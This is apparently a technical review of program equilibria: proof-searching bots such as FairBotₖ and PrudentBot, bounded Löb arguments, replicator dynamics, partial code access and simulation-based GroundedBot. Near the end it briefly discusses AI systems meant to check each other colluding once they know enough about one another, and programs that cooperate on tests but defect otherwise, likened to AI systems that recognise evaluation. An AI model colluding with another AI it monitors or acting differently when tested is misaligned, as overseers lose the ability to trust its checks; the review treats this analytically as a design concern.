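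Suppose PrudentBot has budget k for its cooperation search and a larger budget K for the DefectBot test. For FairBotₖ to pass the test, PrudentBot must find a certificate that a search of budget k fails. By the polynomial upper bound, S has such a certificate of length at most polynomial in k. If the polynomial were k², a K of about 10¹² would be enough for a cooperation budget of one million. With K at least as large as the bound, FairBotₖ passes the test, whatever the answer to the open question about n symbols.

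FairBotₖ must also be able to predict this, because it cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that PrudentBot cooperates. The certificate itself is probably too long to include in that proof, but the proof only has to show that a certificate *exists*. If S has a single proof of this for every k, applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols.

S can certainly do so if K is exponential in k, by considering two cases. If S has no contradiction within the relevant length, S can prove this by checking every string up to that length. If S has one, every sentence follows from it in a few more lines, including the one the test requires. Either way, PrudentBot finds a proof. For a polynomial K, S would have to verify Pudlák's construction for all k at once. This seems possible because the construction is explicit, but it is the step that most needs checking.

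The rest follows the bounded Löb argument for FairBotₖ and CIMCICₖ. A short enough proof that both programs cooperate would give each program the proof of cooperation it searches for. PrudentBot's test also succeeds, so the outcome is (C, C) for large k.

The same budgets work when PrudentBot plays its copy. PrudentBot defects if either of its conditions fails, so a proof that the copy defects against DefectBot only has to certify the failure of the copy's cooperation search, which has the smaller budget k. This avoids a regress in which each test has to certify the failure of the other's larger search. CooperateBot still fails the test at every K, because the sentence that it defects against DefectBot is false.

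A fixed K covers only some opponents, because a FairBot with a budget much larger than k requires a longer certificate, which may exceed K. Extra budget settles only some of the nine undecided pairs. If FairBot's budget is far larger than k, it can certify that CupodTrollBotₖ's search fails, and both cooperate. Extra budget does not help against DBot, which simulates its opponent's match with DefectBot and plays the opposite action. DBot cooperates with FairBot because FairBot's own search against DefectBot fails, so the certificate FairBot needs grows with FairBot's budget.

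Programs with budgets can also use a stronger system, if they may search in more than one system. Duclaux and colleagues exclude this only because all their programs search in S. Pudlák notes that a system that proves S consistent can prove Con(n) in about log n symbols, since it only has to insert n into a general theorem. Let S+1 be S with the added axiom that S is consistent. If the DefectBot test searches in S+1, the certificate for FairBotₖ is short and the test can keep the budget k. The test also covers FairBots with much larger budgets, if those budgets are short enough to write down. S can verify the S+1 proof of the general theorem, so FairBotₖ can prove that the test succeeds, and the bounded Löb argument applies as before.

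The choice between a larger budget and a stronger system matters most against a FairBot that searches for proofs in S+1. A test in S would need proofs that S+1 has no proof of a contradiction within about k symbols. Freund and Pakhomov say it is an open question whether such proofs can have length polynomial in k. Pudlák conjectures that they cannot, and proving his conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP.

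Even with an exponential budget, the opponent could not predict the test by a general proof. Suppose S+1 proved that, for every k, S proves the consistency of S+1 up to k. If S+1 then had a contradiction, S could verify it and would itself be inconsistent, which the added axiom of S+1 rules out. S+1 would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. A test in S+2, which adds the axiom that S+1 is consistent, avoids the problem, just as PA+2 does when proofs may have any length.

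## Payoffs and equilibria in one-shot games

The results so far show which action FairBotₖ takes against a given opponent. A player deciding what to submit also needs to know whether another program would earn more. If both players submit FairBotₖ and k is large enough, neither could earn more by submitting a different program.

### Two copies of FairBotₖ form an equilibrium

Suppose that k is above the threshold at which two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate, so each player gets 2. Now let one player switch to another program q while the other keeps FairBotₖ. Because FairBotₖ is unexploitable, only three outcomes are possible:

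| FairBotₖ's action, then q's | Payoff to the player who switched |
|---|---|
| (C, C) | 2 |
| (D, D) | 1 |
| (D, C) | 0 |

The missing outcome, (C, D), is the only one in which the switching player would get a payoff of 3. No switch therefore gives that player more than 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Choosing q at random doesn't help, since an average of these payoffs is at most 2. A program that never halts doesn't help either, because FairBotₖ returns D against it and its player then gets at most 1 under the default rule.

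This proof uses only the facts that the programs cooperate with each other and that neither is exploitable, so any other pair with these properties, such as FairBotₖ and CIMCICₖ at large budgets, is also an equilibrium.

The programs must be unexploitable by any program a player could submit. Barasz and colleagues give the example of JustBot, which cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot's code differs from FairBot's, but JustBot acts the same way as FairBot against every modal agent, so no modal agent can exploit it. However, a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot, because it cooperates with FairBot, which makes JustBot cooperate with it, and then defects against JustBot. FairBot and JustBot therefore form an equilibrium if players may submit only modal agents, but not if they may submit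 any program.

The proof also needs a large k. At very small budgets FairBotₖ defects against everyone, so two copies form an equilibrium with payoffs of 1 each. But suppose that at some budget FairBotₖ can prove that CooperateBot cooperates but cannot yet prove that its copy does. The two copies then get 1 each, but a player who switches to CooperateBot gets 2, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

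### Why the equilibrium is weak

Under the usual definition, a pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player can increase their payoff by switching programs. The equilibrium is strict if every switch lowers the switching player's payoff, and weak if some switch leaves it unchanged. Two copies of FairBotₖ form a weak equilibrium, because a player who switches to CooperateBot still gets 2. Critch describes a program equilibrium as a pair in which replacing either program would *decrease* its payoff. Two copies of CliqueBot meet that description, since any other program gets at most 1 against CliqueBot, but two copies of FairBotₖ meet only the usual definition.

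The weakness matters because a switch that leaves a player's payoff unchanged can make a later switch profitable. If one player moves from FairBotₖ to CooperateBot, the other can move to DefectBot and get a payoff of 3.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and it is also weak. When both players submit DefectBot, either can switch to FairBotₖ and still get 1. The other then gains by switching to FairBotₖ as well, which raises both payoffs to 2. The players can thus reach mutual cooperation without either losing anything along the way, though the definition of equilibrium does not require them to switch.

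### Nash and correlated equilibria of the base game

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1. A correlated equilibrium is a broader concept, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player their own action. It is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying when the other obeys. For example, two drivers at a traffic light each do best to follow it if the other does, and they avoid a crash without having to guess what the other will do.

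A mediator who recommends a move to each player cannot get them to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player told to play C gains one unit by playing D instead, whatever the mediator told the other player. D is therefore the only recommendation both players will follow, and, as Critch notes, (D, D) is the only correlated equilibrium as well as the only Nash equilibrium. By cooperating, two copies of FairBotₖ earn each player more than any equilibrium of either kind.

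### Eight programs with full access to each other's code

The equilibrium proof allows players to submit any program, but it does not establish which of the many equilibria they will reach. Duclaux and colleagues studied this question with a fixed library of eight programs. In their game, each program receives 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the cooperator receives −1. The table gives each program's payoff at large budgets against the three programs that matter most.

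| Program | How it chooses | Against CooperateBot | Against TitForTatBot | Against FairBotₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | always D | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | copies what the opponent does against CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| OBot | C only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 2 | 3 | 0 |
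| EBot | D if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise C if it cooperates with CooperateBot or with a simulator | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| FairBotₖ | C if it proves that the opponent cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CUPODₖ | D if it proves that the opponent defects | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The results of FairBotₖ's matches with DBot and EBot depend on the open question about certificates for failed searches. The table lists these results under the assumption that no such certificate fits within the budget.

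Players may choose a program at random, so the game has infinitely many equilibria. It is enough to list the extreme ones, which are like the corners of a shape: every other equilibrium is a mixture of them. Using exact arithmetic, Duclaux and colleagues found 21, in three separate groups:

| Programs in use | Extreme equilibria | Probability of (C, C) | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, FairBotₖ | 16 | 1 | 2 |
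| CooperateBot, OBot, EBot | 1 | 11/18 | 3/2 |
| DefectBot, OBot | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle group, each player submits CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both programs cooperate when two CooperateBots meet, when CooperateBot meets OBot, and when two EBots meet. These matches have probabilities 1/4, 1/3 and 1/36, so both programs cooperate with probability 11/18.

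In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit FairBotₖ with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. The payoffs in the first table explain the figure. Suppose one player submits CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and FairBotₖ otherwise. The other player gets 2 from any of these three programs, and the mixture is stable only if no other program gets more:

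- DefectBot gets 3c, so c can be at most 2/3.
- OBot gets 2c + 3t, which must also be at most 2. If c is 2/3, t can be at most 2/9.

These limits allow CooperateBot and TitForTatBot together to make up at most 8/9 of the mixture, so FairBotₖ must make up at least 1/9. Neither DefectBot nor OBot can exploit FairBotₖ's part of the mixture. The minimum share depends on the payoffs. By the same calculation, it is 1/4 if mutual defection gives a payoff of 1 and cooperating with a defector gives 0.

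### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Replicator dynamics is a standard model of how a population moves towards an equilibrium. Programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows when its average payoff is above the population's average and shrinks when it is below. The model doesn't assume that anyone calculates an equilibrium.

Duclaux and colleagues ran it from 1,000 starting populations, drawn uniformly from all possible mixtures of the eight programs. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. FairBotₖ survived in every run, with a final share between about 15 per cent and 100 per cent:

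| Programs left at the end | Runs |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, FairBotₖ | 955 |
| TitForTatBot, FairBotₖ | 30 |
| FairBotₖ alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot, FairBotₖ | 7 |

Once only these three programs are left, each gets 2 from every match, so their shares stop changing. CooperateBot usually survives because the three programs in the library that can exploit it have died out by then.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium of this game, but a small group of FairBots can grow inside a population of DefectBots. Both programs get 0 against DefectBot, and FairBots get 2 against each other. Growth is very slow at first. If FairBotₖ has a small share x, its average payoff is 2x, so its share grows at a rate of about 2x². Starting from one in a million, it needs roughly 500,000 units of time to become common. FairBotₖ can invade the partly cooperative equilibrium in the same way. It gets 3/2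 against that mixture, the same as the programs in it, but it gets 2 against FairBotₖ, while those programs average 5/6.

### How much depends on the library

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the calculation with three other libraries:

| Library | Extreme equilibria | Populations that reach full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| seven programs, without CUPODₖ | 21 | 100% |
| the original eight | 21 | 100% |
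| ten, adding CupodTrollBotₖ and DupocTrollBotₖ | 35 | 97.5% |
| twelve, also adding CIMCICₖ and DIMDIDₖ | 69 | 100% |

DupocTrollBotₖ cooperates unless it proves that its opponent's code is exactly FairBotₖ's, so DefectBot gets 3 against it and FairBotₖ gets 0. In the ten-program library, this advantage sometimes let DefectBot take over while FairBotₖ became extremely rare, and 23 populations were still defecting after a billion units of time. With twelve programs, every population cooperated again. CIMCICₖ acts like FairBotₖ against all eight original programs, but DupocTrollBotₖ cooperates with it.

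The special role of FairBotₖ also depends on the library. Two copies of CIMCICₖ cooperate and are unexploitable, so they form a fully cooperative equilibrium without FairBotₖ. The same is true of two copies of CliqueBot, which none of the four libraries includes. The role of unexploitable programs that cooperate with their own copies does carry over to other libraries. The 97.5 and 100 per cent figures also depend on drawing the starting populations uniformly, whereas a real population might start with almost nothing but DefectBots.

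Whether the certificates fit within the budget is an open question, but the answer makes only a small difference. If they do, FairBotₖ reaches mutual cooperation with DBot and EBot, and two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, with cooperation probabilities of 14/27 and 43/147. Of 1,000 populations, 959 then reach full cooperation and 41 are still defecting after a billion units of time. Overall cooperation is slightly lower than if the certificates do not fit, even though more pairs of programs cooperate. A likely reason is that FairBotₖ gets 2 instead of 3 from DBot and EBot, and so spreads less easily at the start.

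Duclaux and colleagues describe the fully cooperative group as unchanged in this case, but according to their own table of outcomes it must be smaller. One of the original corners is the mixture that submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and FairBotₖ with probability 1/3. Against this mixture, DBot would now get 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from FairBotₖ, an average of 8/3, so the mixture is no longer stable. The minimum share of 1/9 for FairBotₖ stays the same.

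### Why not defect at the last moment?

Another objection is that a running FairBot seems to make a mistake when it prints C. Critch imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, which print their answers at the same time. One of them has just found a proof that the other will print C. Nothing it prints can now affect the other computer, so its player would apparently get 3 if it printed D. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause, therefore favours D.

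Critch replies that it is logically impossible for this program to print D while the other FairBot prints C. The other FairBot prints C only if it has proved that this program prints C. A program that printed D would need different code, and the other FairBot would read that code, find no proof of cooperation and print D as well. No program can therefore get the payoff of 3 against FairBotₖ.

For the player, this answers the objection even in causal terms. The player's choice of code affects what the other program prints, because the other program reads the code first. A player who knows that the opponent has submitted FairBotₖ can therefore accept causal decision theory and still submit FairBotₖ. The disagreement is about an agent that asks, halfway through its own calculation, what would happen if it did something other than what its code makes it do. Critch, and Barasz and colleagues,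 compare this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a large sum in one box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller sum behind. Agents who leave the smaller sum behind end up richer, even though the money is already in place when they choose and taking both boxes seems to cost nothing.

Critch's reply assumes that the code each program reads determines the other player's action. Suppose a player could submit FairBotₖ and then overwrite its answer by hand before the computer prints it. The other program's proof about FairBotₖ would still be correct, but FairBotₖ would no longer determine the player's action. The player could change the answer to D while the other program plays C, so the usual argument for defecting would apply again.

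### From cooperation to any target outcome

The same design works in other games. Take any two-player game with finitely many actions and choose a target outcome, in which the first player plays t₁ and the second plays t₂. Also choose a punishment for each player to use when the other does not go along, m₁ for the first player and m₂ for the second. The first player's program, called TargetBotₖ here, is:

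```
TargetBot_k(opponent):
    let p be the sentence "opponent, run on TargetBot_k's code, plays t₂"
    for each string s of at most k symbols:
        if s is a proof of p in S, play t₁
    play m₁
```

The second player's version swaps the roles. FairBotₖ is the special case in which the target is (C, C) and the punishment is D.

Two such programs with the same target reach it at large budgets. A short proof that both play their parts would give each program the proof it searches for, so the bounded Löb theorem applies as it does to FairBotₖ. To see when the pair is an equilibrium, suppose that the second player switches to another program:

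1. If TargetBotₖ finds its proof, the new program really does play t₂, because S is sound. The outcome is the target, and the second player gains nothing by the switch.
2. If TargetBotₖ finds no proof, it plays m₁. The second player then gets at most the payoff of the best reply to m₁.

The pair of programs is therefore an equilibrium if the target outcome gives each player at least as high a payoff as their best reply to the other's punishment. This is the folk theorem's condition for programs that do not randomise.

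In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only (C, C) and (D, D) meet this condition if programs cannot randomise. If they can, many targets meet it, including unequal ones, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates with probability 3/4. A program that punishes any departure from its target enforces an unequal target as firmly as an equal one.

Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem, but give no insight into how to resolve it. They named this as an open problem.

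### A coordination game with three actions

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-player game in which both players always get the same payoff. Each player chooses one of three actions, called X, Y and Z here. Both get 2 if they both choose X, 1 if they both choose Y, 3 if they both choose Z, and 0 if their actions differ.

Y is the harshest punishment that doesn't use randomness, because the best reply to it yields only 1. Mutual X, mutual Y and mutual Z all give each player at least 1, so any of them can be the target of an equilibrium. If both players submit TargetBotₖ with X as the target and Y as the punishment, they get 2 each at large budgets. A player who switches to a program that always plays Z gets 0, because TargetBotₖ then plays Y. Neither player can gain by switching programs alone, so both stay at 2 even though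 they would prefer 3.

Now suppose the first player submits a program with target Z, the second submits one with target X, and both use Y as the punishment. The first program searches for a proof that the second plays Z. But the second can only play X or Y, so by soundness no such proof exists. The second program's search fails for the same reason. Both programs play Y and each player gets 1, however large the search budgets are.

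A natural repair is to let each program accept either target. Suppose the first program plays Z if it can prove that the second plays Z. Otherwise it plays X if it can prove that the second plays X, and if both searches fail it plays Y. The second program does the same, but tries X before Z. With no limit on proof length, the level-by-level method for modal agents gives the outcome. At each level, a program treats a sentence as provable if the sentence is true at every lower level:

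| Level | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Z | X |
| 1 | X | Z |
| 2 and above | Y | Y |

At level 0 every sentence counts as provable, so each program plays the action it tries first. At level 1 each program matches what the other did at level 0, so their actions differ again. From level 2 on, neither program has played the same action at all lower levels, so both searches fail and both programs play Y. The players again get 1 each, even though each program would have accepted either of the better outcomes. With length limits the result is harder to determine, because each program would have to prove that the other's first search fails.

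If both programs try Z first, they play Z from level 0 onward, and each player gets 3. So the players need to agree on an order for trying the targets, and the proof search does not supply one. When the players' interests coincide, "highest payoff first" is an obvious order, and separate programmers might well choose it.

Lin and colleagues solved this game in another way. They had OpenAI's language model o4-mini write a program for each player in turn, after reading the code of the other player's current program. The programs quickly settled on Z. They also found the best outcome in a harder game, where both players get 11 if they coordinate well and −30 for some mistakes. But these programs do not search for proofs or read each other's code when they run. The procedure also keeps the pair of programs with the highest total payoff. Because the two players always get the same amount, this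 settles which outcome to aim for.

### When the players want different targets

In a bargaining game no such order is obvious. Suppose two players divide 4 units, and each demands 1, 2 or 3. If the demands add up to at most 4, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. The harshest punishment is to demand 3, which leaves the other player at most 1. Every target in which the demands are compatible pays each player at least 1, so all of these targets can be equilibria. They include the equal split, the two splits that give one player 3 and the other 1, and the outcome in which both demand 1 and leave 2 units unclaimed.

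"Highest payoff first" now means something different for each player. If each submits a program that targets a payoff of 3 for its own player, neither program can prove that the other demands 1. Both demand 3 and get nothing. Each player would have got at least 1 by submitting a program that always demands 1.

Oesterheld suggested a softer response to Filan. If an opponent cooperates in a way that favours itself, a program can stay partly cooperative and punish just enough that the opponent doesn't gain from the bias. For example, against a program that always demands 3, it could demand 1 with probability 0.6 and 3 otherwise. The opponent then expects 1.8, less than the 2 it would get from an equal split, and the softer program expects 0.6 instead of nothing. This limits the damage when players disagree, but each programmer must still decide what counts as a fair share, and they may decide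 differently.

### Three or more players

The equilibrium argument extends to larger groups. Suppose there are three players, and each submits a program that plays its part of the target if S proves that the other two play theirs, and otherwise punishes. These programs reach the target at large budgets, by the argument for groups of FairBots. If one player switches to a different program and either remaining program still finds its proof, all three programs play their parts, so the player gains nothing by switching. If neither remaining program finds a proof, both punish.

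In a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player starts with 1 unit, and a player who cooperates gives up 1 unit so that each of the others receives 2. If all three cooperate, each ends with 4. A single defector would end with 5 in the ordinary game, but gets only 1 when the other two players are these programs, because both defect in return.

In other games the right punishment may depend on who has deviated. A program that compares texts can identify which program's text is different, but a failed proof search gives less information. Once one program abandons the target, the other two do so as well, so there is no proof that any of them plays its part.

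Two players might also switch together. In the example above, two players who cooperated only with each other would get 2 each instead of 4. Barasz and colleagues credit Monderer and Tennenholtz with an earlier way to make cooperation safe from such coalitions in Prisoner's Dilemmas with many players.

Barasz and colleagues describe three players who have to split a fixed prize and lose it unless a majority agrees on the division. Suppose the prize is 6 units and the target is 2 each. Any two players can agree on programs that give them 3 each and the third nothing, but the third can then offer one of them 4 and keep 2. In any division, at least one player gets something, and the other two can do better by splitting that player's share between them. So some pair of players can always gain by abandoning the target, however good their programs are at proving what the others will do.

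## Computing cost, partial access to code, and simulation

Two copies of FairBotₖ form a cooperative equilibrium if both can finish their searches and each can read all of the other's code. No computer could finish the search as written, and outside these models a program can often read much less than its opponent's full code.

### What would make the search affordable

Because the full search is infeasible, Duclaux and colleagues prove what FairBotₖ would do instead of running it. Nobody knows how large the search budget k must be for two copies to cooperate, so faster computers alone would not help a programmer choose it.

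A guided search would try the most promising proofs first, as mathematicians do. A program with such a search would still be unexploitable, because it would cooperate only after the checker had accepted a proof. But it might not cooperate with its copy, because the bounded Löb argument relies on FairBotₖ finding *every* proof of at most k symbols, and a guided search may miss some. One would have to show that the search method finds the proofs the argument depends on.

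AI agents found many of the Lean proofs that Duclaux and colleagues report, but those proofs can be any length and can use the soundness of S. FairBotₖ needs a proof in S of at most k symbols, so it cannot use the short argument that CUPODₖ cooperates with it.

Some sentences are much easier to prove than others. When CIMCICₖ plays an exact copy, it needs only a proof of "if a, then a", which a guided search could try first. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld said that the proof remains relatively easy if the copy has different spacing. That is true if proofs can be any length. With a length limit, the two programs search for different sentences, and the direct argument requires checking a proof of up to k symbols inside a proof of at most k symbols.

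The difficulty of proving what an opponent will do also depends on the opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues study programs written in a tiny language with ten kinds of instruction, which makes their behaviour easy to reason about. Nobody ran the searches, so the work doesn't show how much time such simple code would save. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

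Filan interprets the proofs as a stand-in for good beliefs about the other player, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs. Oesterheld agreed with this interpretation. Löb's theorem itself fails for beliefs that are only probable, so this would require a substitute such as Payor's lemma.

### Acting on a belief about the opponent

People can often query an AI model without seeing its parameters, or know only which company built it. To cover such cases, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program the other player might have submitted. A fixed rule, called a transparency map, determines which belief each program produces in its opponent.

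If every program makes its opponent certain of its identity, the result is an ordinary program game. If all programs produce the same belief in their opponents, they reveal nothing, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

FairBotₖ needs a new rule for this setting. For each program in the belief, it searches for a proof that the program would cooperate if it knew it faced FairBotₖ. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it found a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its caution level. Suppose the belief gives FairBotₖ a probability of 0.5, CooperateBot 0.3 and DefectBot 0.2. FairBotₖ finds proofs for itself and CooperateBot, so the total is 0.8, and it cooperates if α is 0.8 but defects if α is 0.9.

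Unlike the original, this version of FairBotₖ can be exploited. Its proofs are still correct, but the actual opponent may be DefectBot, which had a probability of only 0.2 under the belief.

### Changes that the opponent cannot detect

A player has undetectable deviations if they can always change their program's action without changing the opponent's belief. More exactly, for any program they might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, some other program takes that action and looks the same to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and do not randomise, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is (D, D).

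Suppose two programs cooperate, and one player switches to a program that defects but looks the same. The other program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so the player who switched gets 3 instead of 2, and the original pair was not an equilibrium. Two copies of DefectBot remain an equilibrium under every transparency map, because they ignore their beliefs.

A player who secretly overwrites FairBotₖ's answer by hand makes a change that the opponent cannot detect. Cheating can also go undetected when the opponent knows a program only from tests, since the program can cooperate on the test inputs and defect on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter cheating only if a program cannot tell them from the real game. They add that AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them raise the same concern.

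The theorem applies only when beliefs are fairly uninformative. Each possible belief must come from at least as many programs as there are actions, so with eight programs and two actions, there can be at most four different beliefs. The theorem doesn't cover cases where players can hide some changes but not others.

### Eight programs with partial access

Duclaux and colleagues studied such cases in an experiment with the eight programs from their full-access study and the same payoffs. A program's belief gives the highest probability to the actual opponent and less to programs that resemble it less. They measured resemblance in two ways:

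- **By behaviour:** the distance between two programs is the number of opponents in the library against which they act differently.
- **By code:** the distance is the number of edits that turn one program's syntax tree into the other's, divided by the size of the larger tree.

The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so a level of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.44 bits. The table shows the lowest level, in steps of 0.01, at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

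| Caution level | Signals about behaviour | Signals about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Outcomes change abruptly at each threshold. With caution 0.8 and signals about behaviour, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at level 0.47. At level 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle among four programs and both players cooperate about a fifth of the time.

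One can trace some of these thresholds to particular programs by calculating the beliefs, which Duclaux and colleagues do not do. At level 0.44, with signals about behaviour, a program that faces FairBotₖ assigns a probability of 0.58 to its opponent being FairBotₖ. It assigns 0.11 each to TitForTatBot, OBot and CUPODₖ, 0.05 to DefectBot, and the rest to the other three programs. FairBotₖ cooperates with itself, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, whose probabilities add up to 0.70. The threshold for caution 0.7 is therefore the level at which FairBotₖ starts to cooperate with its copy.

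With caution 0.8, FairBotₖ starts to cooperate with its copy only at a level of about 0.59, but TitForTatBot makes full cooperation possible from 0.48. Two copies of TitForTatBot already cooperate somewhat below 0.48, but FairBotₖ can exploit them there. It assigns too little probability to programs it cooperates with, so it defects, while TitForTatBot cooperates with it. At 0.48 FairBotₖ begins to cooperate with TitForTatBot, and then no program in the library gets more than 2 against TitForTatBot. With full access, every fully cooperative equilibrium needed FairBotₖ, whereas here full cooperation becomes possible when FairBotₖ stops exploiting TitForTatBot.

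Programs with caution 1 need full access because, with partial access, every belief assigns some probability to each of the eight programs, including DefectBot. A program that cooperates only conditionally therefore can never reach a total of 1.

These results may not carry over to other kinds of partial access, because the signals here always give the actual opponent the highest probability. They are imprecise but never point to the wrong program. The table also assumes that no certificate of a failed search fits within its budget. If certificates do fit, full cooperation still arises at high levels of access, but when caution is high it also appears in separate ranges at low levels, so there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more access always allows at least as much cooperation, since more access also changes the programs' inputs, which may change their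 actions.

Their main interest is in AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. In that setting, mutual cooperation means collusion, so the designer may want to keep the systems' knowledge of each other below the threshold.

### Simulation that stops at random

A program that can run its opponent doesn't need proofs to respond to the opponent's behaviour. To keep two simulators from running each other forever, Oesterheld proposed in 2019 a version that sometimes cooperates without running a simulation. He called it ε-grounded Fair Bot, shortened here to GroundedBot:

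```
GroundedBot(opponent):
    with probability ε, return C
    otherwise, run opponent on GroundedBot's code
        and return the same action
```

When two copies meet, one simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Each program in this chain has a probability ε of returning C immediately. The probability of at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program returns C and each of the others returns the same move, so both copies cooperate. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 if ε is 0.05.

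To see whether defecting pays, suppose that the opponent defects with probability d. GroundedBot defects only if it runs a simulation in which the opponent defects, which has probability (1 − ε)d. With the payoffs used here, a player always gains 1 unit by defecting and loses 2 units if the other player defects. The opponent's average payoff is therefore

2 + d − 2(1 − ε)d = 2 − (1 − 2ε)d.

If ε is at most 1/2, this is never more than 2, so two copies of GroundedBot form an equilibrium. DefectBot gets 1.1 against GroundedBot if ε is 0.05. Oesterheld uses slightly different payoffs, for which the limit on ε is 2/3.

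A smaller ε makes defection less profitable but the chain of simulations longer. Filan found it wasteful for two programs to simulate each other many times before reaching C. Oesterheld replied that a good compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the simulations, by either drawing the length of the chain at random or working out that the result is always C. But a compiler that did this would be proving something about the programs' code.

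GroundedBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBotₖ does. Oesterheld thinks this may be sensible when a strategic player has chosen the opponent. Such a player might pick at random from a series of programs that starts with CooperateBot. Each later program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program before it, so an agent that defects against CooperateBot would lose the cooperation of the second program.

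### Simulators and proof searchers together

GroundedBot and FairBot choose their actions in very different ways, but Oesterheld proved that they cooperate with each other. Let e be the sentence "GroundedBot returns C against FairBot".

1. Suppose that S proves e. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
2. GroundedBot either returns C immediately or copies FairBot, so it returns C in both cases, and e is true.
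3. S can derive this from the two programs' code, so it proves □e → e. By Löb's theorem it proves e, and both programs cooperate.

GroundedBot's action depends on chance, and S must be able to represent this. Oesterheld therefore treats the random choice as an extra input, a string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, GroundedBot returns C immediately when the first three bits are 0 and otherwise runs its opponent, so the proof only has to consider two cases.

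CIMCIC cooperates with GroundedBot too, and the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem, because GroundedBot's code shows directly that it cooperates if CIMCIC does. PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and GroundedBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore weakens this requirement to a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, PrudentBot and GroundedBot cooperate. With suitable values of ε and θ, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and GroundedBot form a cooperative equilibrium, but CliqueBot defects against all four.

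Oesterheld ignores the limit on proof length for simplicity. The three steps above work for FairBotₖ at every k, so the bounded Löb theorem should extend the result to large k. But GroundedBot would then have to run FairBotₖ with probability 1 − ε and wait for it to finish its search. So when its opponent searches for proofs, GroundedBot doesn't avoid the computing time that the search takes.

### Three or more players

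GroundedBot does not extend directly to larger groups. With three players, it would have to simulate both of the others. If ε is 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process may never end.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by fixing the depth of the simulations in advance. All the programs read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If this count, T, is 0, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence whose counts range from 0 to T − 1. This limits every chain of simulations to a length of at most T.

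The results form a history like that of a repeated game, so a program can detect who defected first, which a failed proof search does not reveal. In one of the paper's examples, players 2 and 3 can each either give every player 3 units or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can transfer 3 units from one of them to the other. All three cooperate in equilibrium if player 1 takes the 3 units from whoever defected first.

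Many of the simulations are repeats. With three players and T = 20, the programs would run about a trillion simulations (4²⁰), of which only 60 are distinct. If the programs store their results, the average running time is finite and grows polynomially with 1/ε. If they don't, it is infinite for small ε, even though the simulations end with probability 1.

With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player more than the minimax value. Without shared random numbers, they can't sustain some of these payoffs, as an example with three pirates shows. The pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14, and the other two get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9.

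Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that only simulate each other cannot sustain full cooperation in this game without shared random numbers. Against their own programs, for instance, the first pirate can defect with probability 3/4. Each of the other pirates then detects a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of whether the first pirate defects in the actual game. Whether they respond with lawyers or by defecting, the first pirate gets more than 10.6 on average.

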